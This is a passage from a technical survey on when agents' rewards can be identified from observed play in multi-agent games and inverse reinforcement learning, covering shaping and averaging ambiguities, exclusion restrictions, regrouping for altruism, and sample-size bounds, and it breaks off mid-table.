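A reward is additively separable if it is the sum of a part that depends on the agent's action and a part that depends on the opponent's, R(s, a, b) = f(s, a) + g(s, b). In a given state, the opponent's action then changes the agent's immediate reward but not how the agent's own actions rank by immediate reward. The only separable averaging terms are those that depend on the opponent's action alone. In a zero-sum game, the opponent's choices provide information about these terms too, because g is also part of the opponent's reward.

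Freihaut and Ramponi argue that zero-sum and separable rewards together are enough to identify the reward up to a constant. They combine the two players' averaged equations to isolate f. A shorter route to an equation of the same kind is to take player 1's averaged equation and subtract its average over player 1's own actions. This removes g and leaves

f(s, a) − Σ_a' μ(a' | s) f(s, a') = λ [ log μ(a | s) + H(μ(· | s)) ] − γ ( E[V(s') | s, a] − E[V(s') | s] ).

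For each state, the left side is a matrix of rank A − 1 applied to the A values of f. So if the right side is known, f is unique up to one constant per state. The same holds for g in Player 2's equation.

In a one-shot game, γ is zero and the right side contains only observed quantities, so the claim is correct. In a Markov game, the right side contains V, which the analyst doesn't observe, and each choice of V gives a different f. Freihaut and Ramponi note that the right side depends on differences in value, but they count only the rank of the matrix on the left.

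The claim fails because of potential shaping. If we shape player 1's reward with φ and player 2's with −φ, the two rewards still sum to zero and every equilibrium stays the same. The rewards also remain separable if the players' actions have additive effects on the expected value of φ(s').

For example, two candidates, A and B, each decide every week whether to advertise. The chance that A leads the polls next week is 0.5, plus 0.3 if A advertises and minus 0.3 if B does. The discount factor is 0.9 and both temperatures are 1. The table gives two possible rewards for A, and B's reward is the negative of A's.

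| | Candidates want to lead | Candidates like to advertise |
|---|---|---|
| A's reward for leading | 5 | 0 |
| A's reward when A advertises | −1 | 0.35 |
| A's reward when B advertises | 1 | −0.35 |
| How often each candidate advertises | 58.7% | 58.7% |
| How often, if advertising stops affecting the polls | 26.9% | 58.7% |

Both rewards are zero-sum and separable, and they differ by much more than a constant.

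The next table counts the free numbers in a two-player Markov game with four states and two actions each.

| Assumption | Unknown rewards, both players | Equations | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 8 | 24 |
| Zero-sum | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Zero-sum and separable | 12 | 8 | 4 |

The last row leaves one free number per state, as in a single-agent problem. If the players' actions don't have additive effects on the next state, there are still four free numbers, but changing them is no longer pure shaping, because it can also involve an averaging term that affects predictions when the players change their policies.

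Play in one equilibrium can't contradict the two assumptions together, because for every V, some separable zero-sum reward fits it. But separability is often implausible. In a one-shot game, it means each player has an action that is best whatever the other does. For the penalties, it would mean shooting left lowers the chance of a goal by 13 points wherever the goalkeeper dives.

### Variables outside the agent's reward

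Firms' profits are seldom zero-sum or separable, so economists usually rely on exclusion restrictions. They look for a variable z that affects the rival's choices but not the agent's own reward. If z is part of the state, the rival follows a different policy for each value of z within a single equilibrium.

Suppose supermarket A and its rival B can each operate in many similar towns. Having a warehouse nearby lowers B's costs but doesn't affect A's profit. B is in the market 20% of the time in towns far from its warehouses and 80% of the time in towns near them. The analyst assumes that A gets nothing when it stays out, and finds that A's average payoff from being in the market is 1.4 in the far towns and −0.4 in the near ones. Let x be A's payoff without the rival and y its payoff with the rival. Then

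0.8x + 0.2y = 1.4

0.2x + 0.8y = −0.4,

so x = 2 and y = −1. Competition costs A 3.

If A's choice doesn't affect the future and its temperature is 1, these averages are its log-odds of being in the market, which correspond to probabilities of 80.2% in far towns and 40.1% in near ones. Otherwise, the analyst first has to account for the future, using the V that follows from the zero reward for staying out, and then solve the two equations.

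In general, split the state into z and everything else, x. For each x and each of the agent's actions a, the averaged reward satisfies

Σ_b π_-i(b | x, z) R_i(x, a, b) = r(x, z, a),

with one equation for each value of z. The unknowns are the rewards against the B joint actions of the opponents. They have a unique solution if and only if the matrix of the opponents' probabilities, with one row for each z, has rank B.

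Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler (2008), in *Asymptotic Least Squares Estimators for Dynamic Games*, derive identification conditions from the equations that characterize equilibrium. Their earlier working paper, *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games* (2002), explains that these equations are linear, so identification depends on whether a linear system has a solution. Restrictions on rewards add rows to the system, and the rewards are unique once it has full rank. In the five-firm entry market, setting the reward for staying out to zero leaves each firm's system 480 independent equations short, and exclusion restrictions have to supply them.

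The usual way to narrow the set, described by Aguirregabiria and colleagues, is to assume that each firm has a state variable that affects its own profit but not its rivals', and that takes at least as many values as the firm has actions. With four rivals and two values each, there are 16 combinations for the 16 unknown rewards in each state. The variables must also change the rivals' choices enough to give the matrix full rank. *Nonparametric and Semiparametric Analysis of a Dynamic Discrete Game* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2009) proves an identification result with exclusion restrictions that also allows continuous states.

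Exclusion restrictions of this kind remove the averaging ambiguity, but the analyst still needs a convention, such as zero reward for staying out, to choose a potential. If A receives a fixed payment when it leaves, this convention changes A's reward only by harmless shaping, and the estimated effect of competition is still correct. But if A's owner has another business that suffers when B is in the market, the estimates of x and y can be wrong.

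The exclusion restriction may also be false. Perhaps A earns less near B's warehouses because B builds them in regions where rents are high. A's payoff could then be 1.4 in far towns and −0.4 in near ones, whether or not B is in the market. With two kinds of town, this explanation fits as well as the original one. With a third kind, where B is in the market 50% of the time, the original explanation predicts an average payoff of 0.5, and any other value would contradict it. Data can therefore reject an exclusion restriction but can't confirm it, because something else, such as rents in this example, could produce the predicted value.

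A rejection is also hard to interpret. Aguirregabiria and colleagues report that exclusion restrictions can be used to test whether firms have correct beliefs about their rivals. A mismatch in the third kind of town could therefore mean either that warehouses affect A's profit or that A misjudges how often B enters.

### Moving one at a time

Many investment models avoid the averaging ambiguity by assuming that a firm's decision affects its rivals' profits only in the next period, an assumption economists call time to build. Firm A's reward this month then depends only on the state and its own action. In the two-firm market, this leaves 8 unknown rewards per firm and 4 equations, so 4 of the rewards remain free.

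As an earlier section showed, play in a single equilibrium can't contradict the assumption that A's reward is independent of B's current action. But the freedom that remains in choosing A's reward can still cause errors. To keep the reward independent of that action, the analyst must average the shaping term over B's policy. If B's action affects the expected value of φ(s'), that average is correct only while B's policy stays the same.

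Blevins (2025), in *Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games*, studies games in which firms get chances to act at random moments, and never two at once. Each firm earns a flow of profit that depends on the state, and pays or receives a lump sum when it acts. Suppose its only actions are to wait or to switch, which means entering or leaving the market. With a temperature of 1,

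log( h_1(s) / h_0(s) ) = ψ(s) + V(s⁺) − V(s).

Here h_1 is the rate at which the firm switches and h_0 is the rate at which it considers switching but decides to wait. The lump sum is ψ, and s⁺ is the state after the switch. The rival's choice probabilities don't appear in the equation, because the rival can't move at the same instant. However, the observer doesn't know h_0, because a firm that considers switching but decides to wait leaves no record.

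With M states, each firm has M equations and 3M unknowns (h_0, ψ and V), so the analyst needs 2M more restrictions. Once the unknowns are known, the flow profits follow from the equation for V. The five-firm market needs 64 restrictions per firm, compared with 992 in discrete time. Blevins points out that the number per firm doesn't depend on the number of firms, so the total grows linearly, whereas in discrete time it grows exponentially. This holds for a fixed number of states, but in an entry game every additional firm doubles the number of states, so the total still grows exponentially, though more slowly than in discrete time.

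Blevins suggests assuming that the lump sum and the overall rate of decisions are the same in every state. Each assumption gives M − 1 restrictions, which by Blevins's count leaves only two to find. But in a market with two firms and two levels of demand, two more are not enough. The equations link two states only if the firm can move between them by itself. Here, each linked pair consists of the firm being in the market and being out of it, with demand and the rival's status held fixed. There are four such pairs, and adding the same number to both values in a pair changes none of the equations. The analyst therefore needs at least four restrictions that involve the values. Assuming that the firm earns no flow profit while it is out of the market provides four, one for each pair.

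Observers often have monthly or yearly records rather than the exact time of each move. Different sets of transition rates can then imply the same changes from one record to the next. Blevins shows that the structure of the game usually excludes all but one set, because a firm can't enter on another's behalf and two firms can't move at the same instant. Under a technical condition on the rates, this holds for any game in which two or more firms each have two actions and their own state variables.

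Assumptions about timing can sometimes be tested against data. Blevins reanalyzed records of 162 city buses whose manager decided when to replace their engines. Assuming that the manager considers each bus once a month on average, the estimated cost of mileage is 0.53, in units of the temperature. When Blevins also estimated the rate of decisions, it was about one every 31 months, and the estimated cost of mileage rose to 1.26. The test strongly rejects the monthly rate (p = 0.00002), though it relies on other assumptions, such as a running cost that rises in proportion to mileage.

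## How many environments and opponent policies are needed

An analyst who doesn't want to restrict the form of the reward can look for more varied data instead. A second transition kernel can remove the shaping ambiguity, and further opponent policies can remove the averaging ambiguity. The analyst needs both kinds of variation if an agent's reward may depend arbitrarily on everyone's actions.

### Two environments for one agent

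If a single agent has the same reward in two environments, a reward difference can stay hidden only if it is a shaping term for both:

φ_1(s) − γ_1 E_1[φ_1(s') | s, a] = φ_2(s) − γ_2 E_2[φ_2(s') | s, a]  for all s and a.

Constant functions always solve this equation, and the condition of Cao and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is that no other functions do. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) rewrote this as an easily checked rank condition and proved that it is also necessary. Let P_k,a be the matrix of transition probabilities for action a in environment k. Placing I − γ_1 P_1,a and I − γ_2 P_2,a side by side for each action, and stacking these pairs for all the actions, gives a matrix with 2M columns, where M is the number of states. Its rank must be 2M − 1.

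The condition often holds. Rolland and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 for every pair. The condition also held for an agent on a grid of 100 squares whose moves went astray 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other.

The two environments can have the same kernel if their discount factors differ. The two policies then determine the reward up to a constant, unless some nonconstant function of the next state has the same expected value whatever the agent does. When firm A is alone in its market, no such function exists, because its choice this month is its state next month. An observer can therefore recover A's reward up to a constant by seeing how A behaves before and after it learns that the market may close, provided the observer knows both discount factors.

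Some rewards don't affect behavior in any environment. Suppose a firm earns an extra 3 whenever it rains. It can't influence the weather, so its choices never reflect this income. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments identifies the reward if part of the state evolves independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. Predicting behavior can still be possible without identifying the reward. They simulated an agent crossing a grid in changing wind, and observing it under four wind distributions was enough to predict its behavior under others. In general, observing an agent in two environments is enough to predict its behavior in a third if and only if observing it in the third would not narrow the set of possible rewards any further.

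### Shaping under every opponent policy

Liu and Lin ask how much variation an analyst needs in a game. Each of their measurements combines a kernel, the opponents' policy and the agent's choice probabilities in response. The analyst knows the discount factor and the distribution of the noise, and both must be the same in every measurement, as must the agent's reward. If firm A's costs rise between two measurements, for example, the analyst may mistake the effect for a response to B.

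As before, the reward has MAB unknown values, where A is the number of the agent's actions and B is the number of its opponents' joint actions. Each measurement supplies M(A − 1) equations. Because behavior doesn't determine the constant, the combined equations have rank at most MAB − 1.

The first obstacle is shaping, which, as an earlier section showed, leaves the agent's best response to every opponent policy unchanged. Even if an analyst observes a thousand policies of B under one transition kernel, M numbers remain undetermined. A subsidy that changes how often B enters changes B's policy but not the kernel, so it does not help determine them.

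Under two kernels, P and Q, a hidden shaping term has to satisfy the equation for two environments, with joint actions in place of the agent's own. A simple case shows that two kernels can be enough. Suppose that the state never changes under P. Under Q, one joint action moves the state to the next one in a cycle through all the states, and every other joint action leaves it unchanged. For the joint actions that leave the state unchanged, the equation reduces to φ_1 = φ_2. For the one that moves it, the equation then requires φ_1 to be equal in neighboring states, so φ_1 is constant. Liu and Lin show that φ_1 must be constant for almost every pair of kernels.

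### Averaging under every kernel

The other obstacle is having too few opponent policies. In the earlier advertising market, advertising costs the firm 1 and high demand earns it 5. A second reward could add 10 when the rival advertises in low demand or doesn't advertise in high demand.

| How often the rival advertises in low demand | In high demand | How often the firm advertises, first reward | Second reward |
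|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 58.7% | 58.7% |
| 20% | 80% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 58.7% | 87.8% |

The extra reward averages 5 in both states under the rival's first policy and 2 in both states under the second. Under each of these policies, the firm therefore expects the same extra reward every month whatever it does and whatever the kernel. Under the third policy, the extra reward averages 2 in low demand and 8 in high demand, which gives the firm another reason to raise demand.

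Liu and Lin generalize this argument. Suppose the analyst has observed E opponent policies. Look for a reward difference δ(s, b) that doesn't depend on the agent's own action and whose average under each policy e is the same number c_e in every state:

Σ_b π_e(b | s) δ(s, b) = c_e  for all s and e.

As mentioned earlier, no kernel can reveal such a difference. There are MB + E unknowns, counting the c_e, and ME equations, so at least MB − (M − 1)E directions remain free. One of them is the constant. To remove the others, the analyst needs

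E ≥ (MB − 1)/(M − 1).

This means three policies when B = 2, regardless of the number of states, and B + 1 policies when there are at least as many states as joint actions.

B policies are not always enough, even though B different averages usually determine B numbers. If the opponents' choices never depend on the state, the agent can't influence them, and any reward that depends only on their actions stays hidden. The supermarket example in the previous section needed only two rival policies because the analyst assumed that A gets nothing when it stays out, whatever its rival does. That assumption fixes the potential and rules out hidden rewards of this kind.

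### The smallest sufficient design

Liu and Lin prove that two kernels and ⌈(MB − 1)/(M − 1)⌉ opponent policies can be enough to determine an unrestricted reward up to a constant (the brackets mean rounding up). Their proof constructs a design in which the analyst sees the agent respond to every policy under both kernels:

1. Under the first kernel, every state is equally likely next, whatever anyone does. The agent's choices then depend only on this period's reward. They reveal how the reward differs between the agent's actions, for each state and each joint action of the opponents.
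2. Under the second kernel, one of the agent's actions makes the state more likely to move around a cycle. How often the agent takes this action reveals how the averaged reward of its reference action differs between neighboring states.
3. The analyst chooses the policies so that only a constant δ can satisfy the equations above. The averages from step 2 then determine the rest of the reward up to a constant.

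Two states, two own actions and two rival actions give 8 unknown rewards. The next table gives the rank for the advertising market, using the three rival policies above in order. The second kernel applies after customers install ad blockers, when the firm's own advertising no longer affects demand.

| Kernels | Rival policies under each | Equations | Rank | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
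| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 12 | 7 | 1 |

In an example of this size, Liu and Lin also found a rank of 6 with three policies under one kernel, and 7 after adding a second kernel. With one kernel, the two remaining numbers are φ(L) and φ(H). With two kernels and two policies, they are the constant and the extra reward from the previous table.

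Each of the three policies can be plotted as a point, with the rival's advertising rate in low demand on one axis and its rate in high demand on the other. The rank reaches 7 only if the three points don't all lie on one line. Three policies that ignore demand therefore can't reach rank 7, however different they are, because each has the same rate in both demand states and all three points lie on the diagonal. The points can be very close together and still give rank 7, but the rank doesn't indicate how precisely the analyst can measure the reward, which the next section covers.

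In the advertising market, three rival policies before the ad blockers and one afterward are enough, rather than all six combinations of kernel and policy. The rival may respond to the ad blockers in any way, which helps in practice because a new kernel usually changes the opponents' behavior too.

An experimenter can also produce new policies by paying the opponents. Liu and Lin show that near a well-behaved equilibrium, small payments can move each opponent's choice probabilities in any direction. They show that the same number of kernels and policies can identify both the reward and the discount factor if the experimenter makes small randomized payments of known size to the agent.

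The requirements apply to one agent at a time. Once A's reward is known up to a constant, the analyst can compute A's best response to any policy of B under any known kernel. To find a new equilibrium, the analyst must also learn B's reward, which requires A's policy to vary.

### Rivals with simpler effects

The number of joint actions doubles with every rival that can be in or out of the market, so the number of policies soon becomes unrealistic. Economists seldom leave the effects of rivals unrestricted, though. Suppose the reward has the form

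R(s, a, b) = Σ_k f_k(b) θ_k(s, a),

with K known functions f_k, which can be combined to give a constant. Liu and Lin prove that K then replaces B in the formula for the number of policies. The table gives the number for five rivals and at least 32 states.

| Assumption about the rivals' effects | K | Policies needed with two kernels |
|---|---|---|
| They have none | 1 | 1 |
| Every active rival has the same effect | 2 | 3 |
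| Each rival has its own effect, and the effects add up | 6 | 7 |
| Pairs of rivals can also interact | 16 | 17 |
| None | 32 | 33 |

When K is smaller than B, a single kernel can be enough. A shaping term contains the expected value of φ(s'), which depends on the rivals' actions through the kernel. If this dependence doesn't have the form that the analyst allows for rewards, that restriction rules out the shaping term. Liu and Lin show that for almost every kernel, this leaves only the constant undetermined. However, using a single kernel requires more policies. With five additive rivals, 64 states and two actions for the agent, it requires at least 12 policies instead of 7, and 13 can be enough.

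The exceptions to "almost every kernel" include some natural ones. If each rival adds a fixed amount to the chance of high demand, the shaping terms are additive across rivals, so an analyst who assumes additive rewards still needs a second kernel.

Entry markets are another exception. In the two-firm market, next month's state is what both firms do this month, so there is no second kernel to observe. Many models add a level of demand to the state, and demand can change differently in different environments. Liu and Lin prove that even then, two kernels leave at least as many free numbers as there are levels of demand. Some of these come from a φ that depends only on last month's actions. Its shaping term doesn't involve demand, so it is a shaping term under both kernels. With two firms, this gives four free numbers. They don't affect predictions as long as the state still includes last month's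 actions and the discount factor stays the same. A known change in the discount factor would identify three of them, leaving the constant.

### Agents who care about their partners

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, get their variation by regrouping the agents. Each agent i has an intrinsic reward r_i(s, a_i), which depends on the state and its own action, and an altruism level w_i. In a group of n agents, its total reward is

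R_i = r_i(s, a_i) + w_i × (the average of r_k(s, a_k) over its n − 1 partners).

A selfish agent has w_i = 0. An agent with w_i = 1 gives its partners' average reward as much weight as its own, and an agent with a negative w_i prefers its partners to do badly. The model assumes that the agents know each other's intrinsic rewards and that each agent is equally altruistic toward all its partners.

Observing one group leaves a shaping ambiguity for each agent, even if the analyst knows the altruism levels. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore observe each agent in two groups. The new partners behave differently, so the agent faces a new averaged kernel. If the agent is selfish and the two averaged kernels satisfy the rank condition of Rolland and colleagues, its intrinsic reward is identified up to a constant. With n + 1 agents in groups of n, three groups are enough for every agent to appear at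 least twice.

### How a new partner can remove shaping

Liu and Lin prove that no change in opponents' behavior removes shaping under a fixed kernel, but here a change of opponent does. Both results hold because they concern different sets of possible rewards. In the advertising market, the firm's true reward doesn't depend on the rival's action. The table compares it with two rewards that fit the firm's behavior when the rival advertises half the time, both with φ(L) = 0 and φ(H) = 10. One contains the shaping term itself, which varies with the rival's action. The other contains that term's average over the rival's original policy, so it depends only on demand and the firm's own action.

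| How often the rival advertises in low demand | In high demand | True reward | Averaged shaping | Full shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 58.7% | 58.7% | 58.7% |
| 20% | 80% | 64.8% | 75.6% | 64.8% |

The average is correct only for the rival's original policy. If the analyst knows that the firm's reward doesn't depend on the rival, only averaged shaping is possible, and data from the new rival reveal it. The firm now faces a different averaged kernel with the same averaged reward, just as a single agent would in a second environment. If the reward may depend on the rival's action, full shaping is also possible, and it predicts the correct behavior against every rival. Liu and Lin's count is consistent with this analysis, since one suitable kernel and two opponent policies are enough when K = 1.

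So the result depends on the assumption that an agent's intrinsic reward doesn't depend on its partners' actions. Villin and Dimitrakakis argue that this isn't restrictive, because the state can record any interaction, but recording it can make the rank condition fail. Suppose the state of the two-firm market records last month's actions, so that competition can lower a firm's profit a month later. If A's reward is then changed to be 1.8 lower in every month it is in the market and 2 higher in the month after, the change is a shaping term that depends only on A's own actions, so no change of partner can reveal it.

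### Separating altruism from self-interest

For altruistic agents, Villin and Dimitrakakis state a stronger theorem, that the observer can recover all the altruism levels exactly and all the intrinsic rewards up to constants if the rank condition holds for every agent. This isn't quite true as stated, because the proof also needs the partners' average rewards to vary between states. An agent can't affect its partners' current actions, so its altruism matters only if it can bring about states in which they earn more. In a game with one state, the rank condition holds automatically, but altruism never affects behavior, so the observer can't recover its level.

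The intrinsic rewards can also remain ambiguous when the altruism levels are known. Suppose three firms work in pairs in the advertising market and all have an altruism level of 1, so both firms in a pair want to maximize their joint reward. If every firm earns 5 more in high demand and pays 2.7 more to advertise, each pair's joint reward rises by 10 in high demand and falls by 2.7 for each firm that advertises. Apart from a constant, this change is a shaping term, so no pair changes its behavior. This can happen even when the rank condition holds for all three firms, for example if one prefers to advertise in high demand, another prefers to advertise in low demand and the third has no preference.

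The proof does not cover this case because it assumes that a change in agent i's values fully offsets any change in that agent's intrinsic reward, whereas here the partner's reward changes too. If every altruism level is zero, policies that satisfy the rank condition leave only the constants undetermined. The equations are polynomial in the altruism levels, so for the same policies, other solutions like the one here can appear only at special combinations of those levels.

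Villin and Dimitrakakis tested regrouping in random games with 512 states, where three of four agents played at a time. Their main method first infers the agents' policies and then searches for rewards under which these policies are close to logit responses. They scaled the errors so that random guessing would give an error of about 1. The error in the altruism levels was 0.024 with data from all four possible groups and 0.352 with the same amount of data from one group. The error in the intrinsic rewards was about seven times as large with one group as with four.

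A second method, which computes the logit equilibrium for each candidate reward, gained much less from regrouping. Its altruism error was 0.040 with four groups and 0.059 with one. In theory, one group leaves a free number per state for each agent, so something else must have narrowed the possible rewards. The likely reason is that every true intrinsic reward was 0 or 1 and the methods were given these limits. Most shaping terms would push some reward outside them.

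The other experiment used a kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, with 3,420 states. Two of three simulated chefs worked each shift, and all were selfish or slightly hostile, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. One liked delivering soup, one liked cooking it and one liked both. After inferring their rewards, Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced a chef with an AI partner and varied its altruism. They measured how much the remaining chef's results differed from those with a partner that knew the true rewards.

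| Data and method | Error in intrinsic rewards | Error in the chef's results |
|---|---|---|
| All three pairs, main method | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| One pair, main method | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| One pair, an earlier method | 0.330 | 0.450 |

When the AI partner used the rewards inferred by the earlier method, making it more altruistic didn't help the chef and sometimes made things worse, because its estimate of what the chef wanted was wrong.

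## Estimation and the amount of data required

The rank conditions in the previous sections assume that the analyst knows every choice probability exactly. In practice, the analyst must estimate these probabilities from data. Small errors in the estimates can cause large errors in the inferred rewards when agents rarely take some actions or when opponents behave almost the same way in every environment.

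### Two-step estimation

One way to estimate rewards is to guess them, solve the game, compare the predicted play with the observed play, and adjust the guess. Solving a game with many states is slow, though, and the game may have several equilibria under the guessed rewards, in which case it's unclear which one to compare with the observed play.

Hotz and Miller (1993) found a shortcut for single agents. Choice probabilities determine the differences in value between actions, so the analyst can get these differences from the record instead of solving for them. In a game, the method works as follows:

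1. Count how often each agent takes each action in each state, and how often each next state follows.
2. Average the estimated kernel over the opponents' observed frequencies.
3. Multiply the agent's log-odds by its temperature to get the differences in value.
4. Put these numbers into the linear equations derived earlier for the rewards that fit. Add enough restrictions or environments to satisfy a rank condition, and solve for the rewards by least squares.

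Economists call this two-step estimation, because the analyst first estimates probabilities and then solves for rewards. The second step doesn't require solving for an equilibrium, because the analyst takes the opponents' policies from the data and computes the agent's future values by inverting one matrix. The analyst has to solve the game only to predict how everyone would behave after a change to the game.

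Aguirregabiria and Mira (2007) and Bajari, Benkard and Levin (2007) were among those who adapted the method to games. Aguirregabiria and Mira look for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely, given the estimated policies. They can then replace the estimated policies with the ones these rewards imply, and repeat. Bajari, Benkard and Levin simulate the future under the estimated policies and look for rewards under which each firm does better with its own policy than with the alternatives. According to Aguirregabiria and colleagues, such methods let economists estimate games much more complex than those they can usually solve.

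In the example of the firm that is alone in its market, the temperature is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the reward for staying out or leaving is zero. If the record covers 100 months as an incumbent, with 10 exits, and 100 months as an outsider, with 20 entries, the two steps give a monthly profit of 0.33 and a sunk cost of 3.58, as before. If the firm had left only 5 times, the estimates would be 0.45 and 4.33. With a true exit rate of 10%, about 6% of records of this length would show 5 exits or fewer.

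### Rare actions

The logarithm magnifies errors in small probabilities. If the true probability of an action is 50% and the analyst estimates 49.5%, the logarithm is off by 0.01. If the true probability is 1% and the estimate is 0.5%, it is off by 0.69. If the action never appears in the record, the estimated log-odds are infinite. An action with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 visits to a state.

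Analysts can avoid infinite estimates by smoothing the frequencies. Liu and Lin, for example, add one half to every count. But with two actions and eight visits to a state, this limits the estimated log-odds to between -2.83 and 2.83, so an action that is much worse than the alternative looks the same as one that is only somewhat worse.

The amount of data required grows quickly as agents become less noisy. Suppose one of two actions is worth 5 less than the other. At a temperature of 1, the agent takes the worse action 0.67% of the time, and the analyst needs about 1,500 visits to see it ten times. At a temperature of 0.5, the analyst needs about 220,000 visits.

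### Error bounds

An agent's rewards against an opponent's rare actions are also hard to estimate, as an earlier section showed. Freihaut and Ramponi prove a bound that shows both effects. Write μ and ν for the true policies of players 1 and 2, and put hats on the estimates. The error in player 1's reward R(s, a, b) is then at most

[ λ |log μ(a | s) − log μ̂(a | s)| + γ D + R_max TV(ν, ν̂) ] / ( ν(b | s) ν̂(b | s) ).

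D is the largest error in the expected value of the next state, and R_max is the largest possible reward. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If player 2 plays b 1% of the time, the denominator is about 0.0001. The bound compares a reward that fits the true play with a corresponding reward that fits the estimated play, so it covers sampling error but not the ambiguity that would remain with unlimited data.

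They then ask how many samples are enough. They don't require the recovered rewards to be accurate, only that equilibria computed from them are nearly equilibria of the true game, so that no player can gain more than ε by deviating. With M states, A and B actions for the two players, and a probability of at least Δ for every action, the number of samples is of the order of

γ² R_max² M A B / ( (1 − γ)⁴ ε² Δ⁴ ),

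apart from logarithmic factors. If the rarest action has a probability of 1% instead of 10%, the bound is 10,000 times as large. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 has about the same effect. This number of samples is sufficient, but fewer may be enough in practice.

The result also assumes that the analyst can choose any state and joint action, observe what follows, and sample every combination equally often. That is possible with a simulator but not with records of past play. If two firms independently take some action 1% of the time in a given state, they take both actions together about once in 10,000 visits to that state.

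*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* gives bounds for zero-sum games in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Its method also has two steps: estimate the players' policies, then find the weights θ by least squares. Suppose the rank condition holds and the total variation errors in the two policies are at most ε_1/2 and ε_2/2, with ε_1 and ε_2 smaller than the probability of the respective player's rarest action. For small errors, the squared error in θ is then at most proportional to

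(m + 1) ε_1² + (n + 1) ε_2²,

where m and n are the numbers of actions. If the analyst estimates the policies by counting N independent observations, the squared error in the payoff matrix is at most of the order of (m² + n²)/N. So halving the error takes about four times as much data, as does doubling the number of actions for both players.

For Markov games, the paper proves a similar rate in the number of recorded episodes, provided that play reaches every state often enough. But the guarantee starts to apply only after a minimum number of episodes, which grows with the inverse square of the rarest action's probability. The paper's own simulated game has four states, six time steps and five actions per player. If every state were equally likely and the rarest action had a probability of 5%, a guarantee that holds 85% of the time would need nearly a million episodes. The simulations used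 far fewer observations:

| Sample size | Error in rewards | Error in equilibrium policies |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

With ten times as much data, the error in the policies fell by a factor of 2.9, close to the 3.2 expected from the usual square-root rate. The error in the rewards fell only by a factor of 1.7 and seems to be leveling off at about 1.2, probably because play in this model determines rewards only up to a constant. The recovered rewards were still noticeably wrong even though they reproduced behavior almost perfectly.

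In a one-shot game with six actions per player and six features that violated the rank condition, the paper's estimates also didn't converge to the true payoffs, even with a million observations, but the equilibrium they implied did converge to the true one.

Virk and colleagues prove that the errors in the weights and in the temperature both shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so not knowing the temperature doesn't slow the rate. They assume that the rank condition holds, that the analyst knows the length of the weight vector, and that every action's probability stays above some positive minimum. In simulated one-shot games, the errors shrank approximately as N^−0.49 for the weights and N^−0.48 for the temperature. Their theorem for Markov games assumes a known transition kernel, but estimating the kernel from the same simulated records made almost no difference.

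These rates can be misleading, because each bound also contains a constant that may be very large. In Virk and colleagues' bound, the constant depends on the probability of the rarest action and on how close the equations are to violating the rank condition.

The results for one-shot games also assume independent observations, whereas data from a dynamic setting usually form one long chain in which each state depends on the last. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, study such chains for a single agent. They estimate the policy by maximum likelihood with a penalty for complexity, then use least squares to choose one of the rewards consistent with that policy. They bound the error of this method and, for rewards with a fixed potential, prove a limit on how accurate any method can be.

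### Identified but barely measured

In the supermarket example, A's payoff from being in a market is x without its rival B and y with B. If B is in the market a fraction q of the time, A's average payoff is x + q(y − x). An analyst who compares two kinds of town can therefore estimate the effect of competition, y − x, by dividing the difference in A's average payoff by the difference in q.

Suppose the estimated difference in average payoffs is off by 0.01. If B's rate is 20% in one kind of town and 80% in the other, the error in the effect of competition is 0.01/0.6, or about 0.017. If the rates are 50% and 51%, the rank condition still holds, but the error is 0.01/0.01, or 1.

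The difference in the data required is even larger. Assume that A's temperature is 1, that its choice doesn't affect the future, and that it is in the market about half the time. To estimate the effect of competition with a standard error of 1, the analyst needs about 22 observations from each kind of town in the first case and 80,000 in the second. This calculation includes only the noise in A's choices and treats B's rates as known.

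With several rivals, the analyst may also want to know how their effects interact. Suppose A earns 1 more if rivals B and C do the same thing and 1 less if they do different things. If B and C are each in the market half the time and choose independently, this part of A's reward averages zero, and it still does if only B changes its rate. If both raise their rates to 51%, the average becomes 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. At that rate, a reward that is 1 higher when B is in and 1 lower when B is out would average 0.02. The interaction is much harder to detect because its average is the product of two small changes.

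Liu and Lin turn this into a general bound. Suppose that in every state and environment, each opponent's action probabilities differ from a common baseline by at most η in total. For an opponent with two actions, moving from 50% to 51% is a distance of 0.02. Let d be the largest number of opponents whose actions can interact in the agent's reward. Let σ measure how visible the least visible reward difference is, as the change in the agent's log-odds per unit of reward. Then either the reward isn't identified up to a constant, or

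σ ≤ κ η^d,

where κ doesn't depend on how many kernels or policies the analyst observes, or on what the kernels are.

The proof uses a reward difference that depends on d opponents' actions but not on the agent's own. Because this difference doesn't change how the agent's actions compare in immediate reward, it can affect behavior only through future rewards. Its average under each observed policy is at most proportional to η^d, for the same reason as in the example with two rivals. The kernel determines how strongly these averages affect the agent's choices, but no kernel can multiply them by more than 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 18 if γ = 0.9. More kernels therefore can't make up for opponents who behave almost the same way everywhere.

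The argument relies on the opponents choosing independently given the state. If B and C could coordinate, they could change how often their actions match without changing how often each takes any given action, and the interaction would be easier to detect. The model rules out such coordination by assuming independent private shocks.

Because the standard error is proportional to 1/(σ√n), the amount of data required is at least of order η^(−2d). The table shows how much more data is needed in a market with five rivals if their policies vary a tenth as much.

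| Assumption about the rivals' effects | d | Increase in data required |
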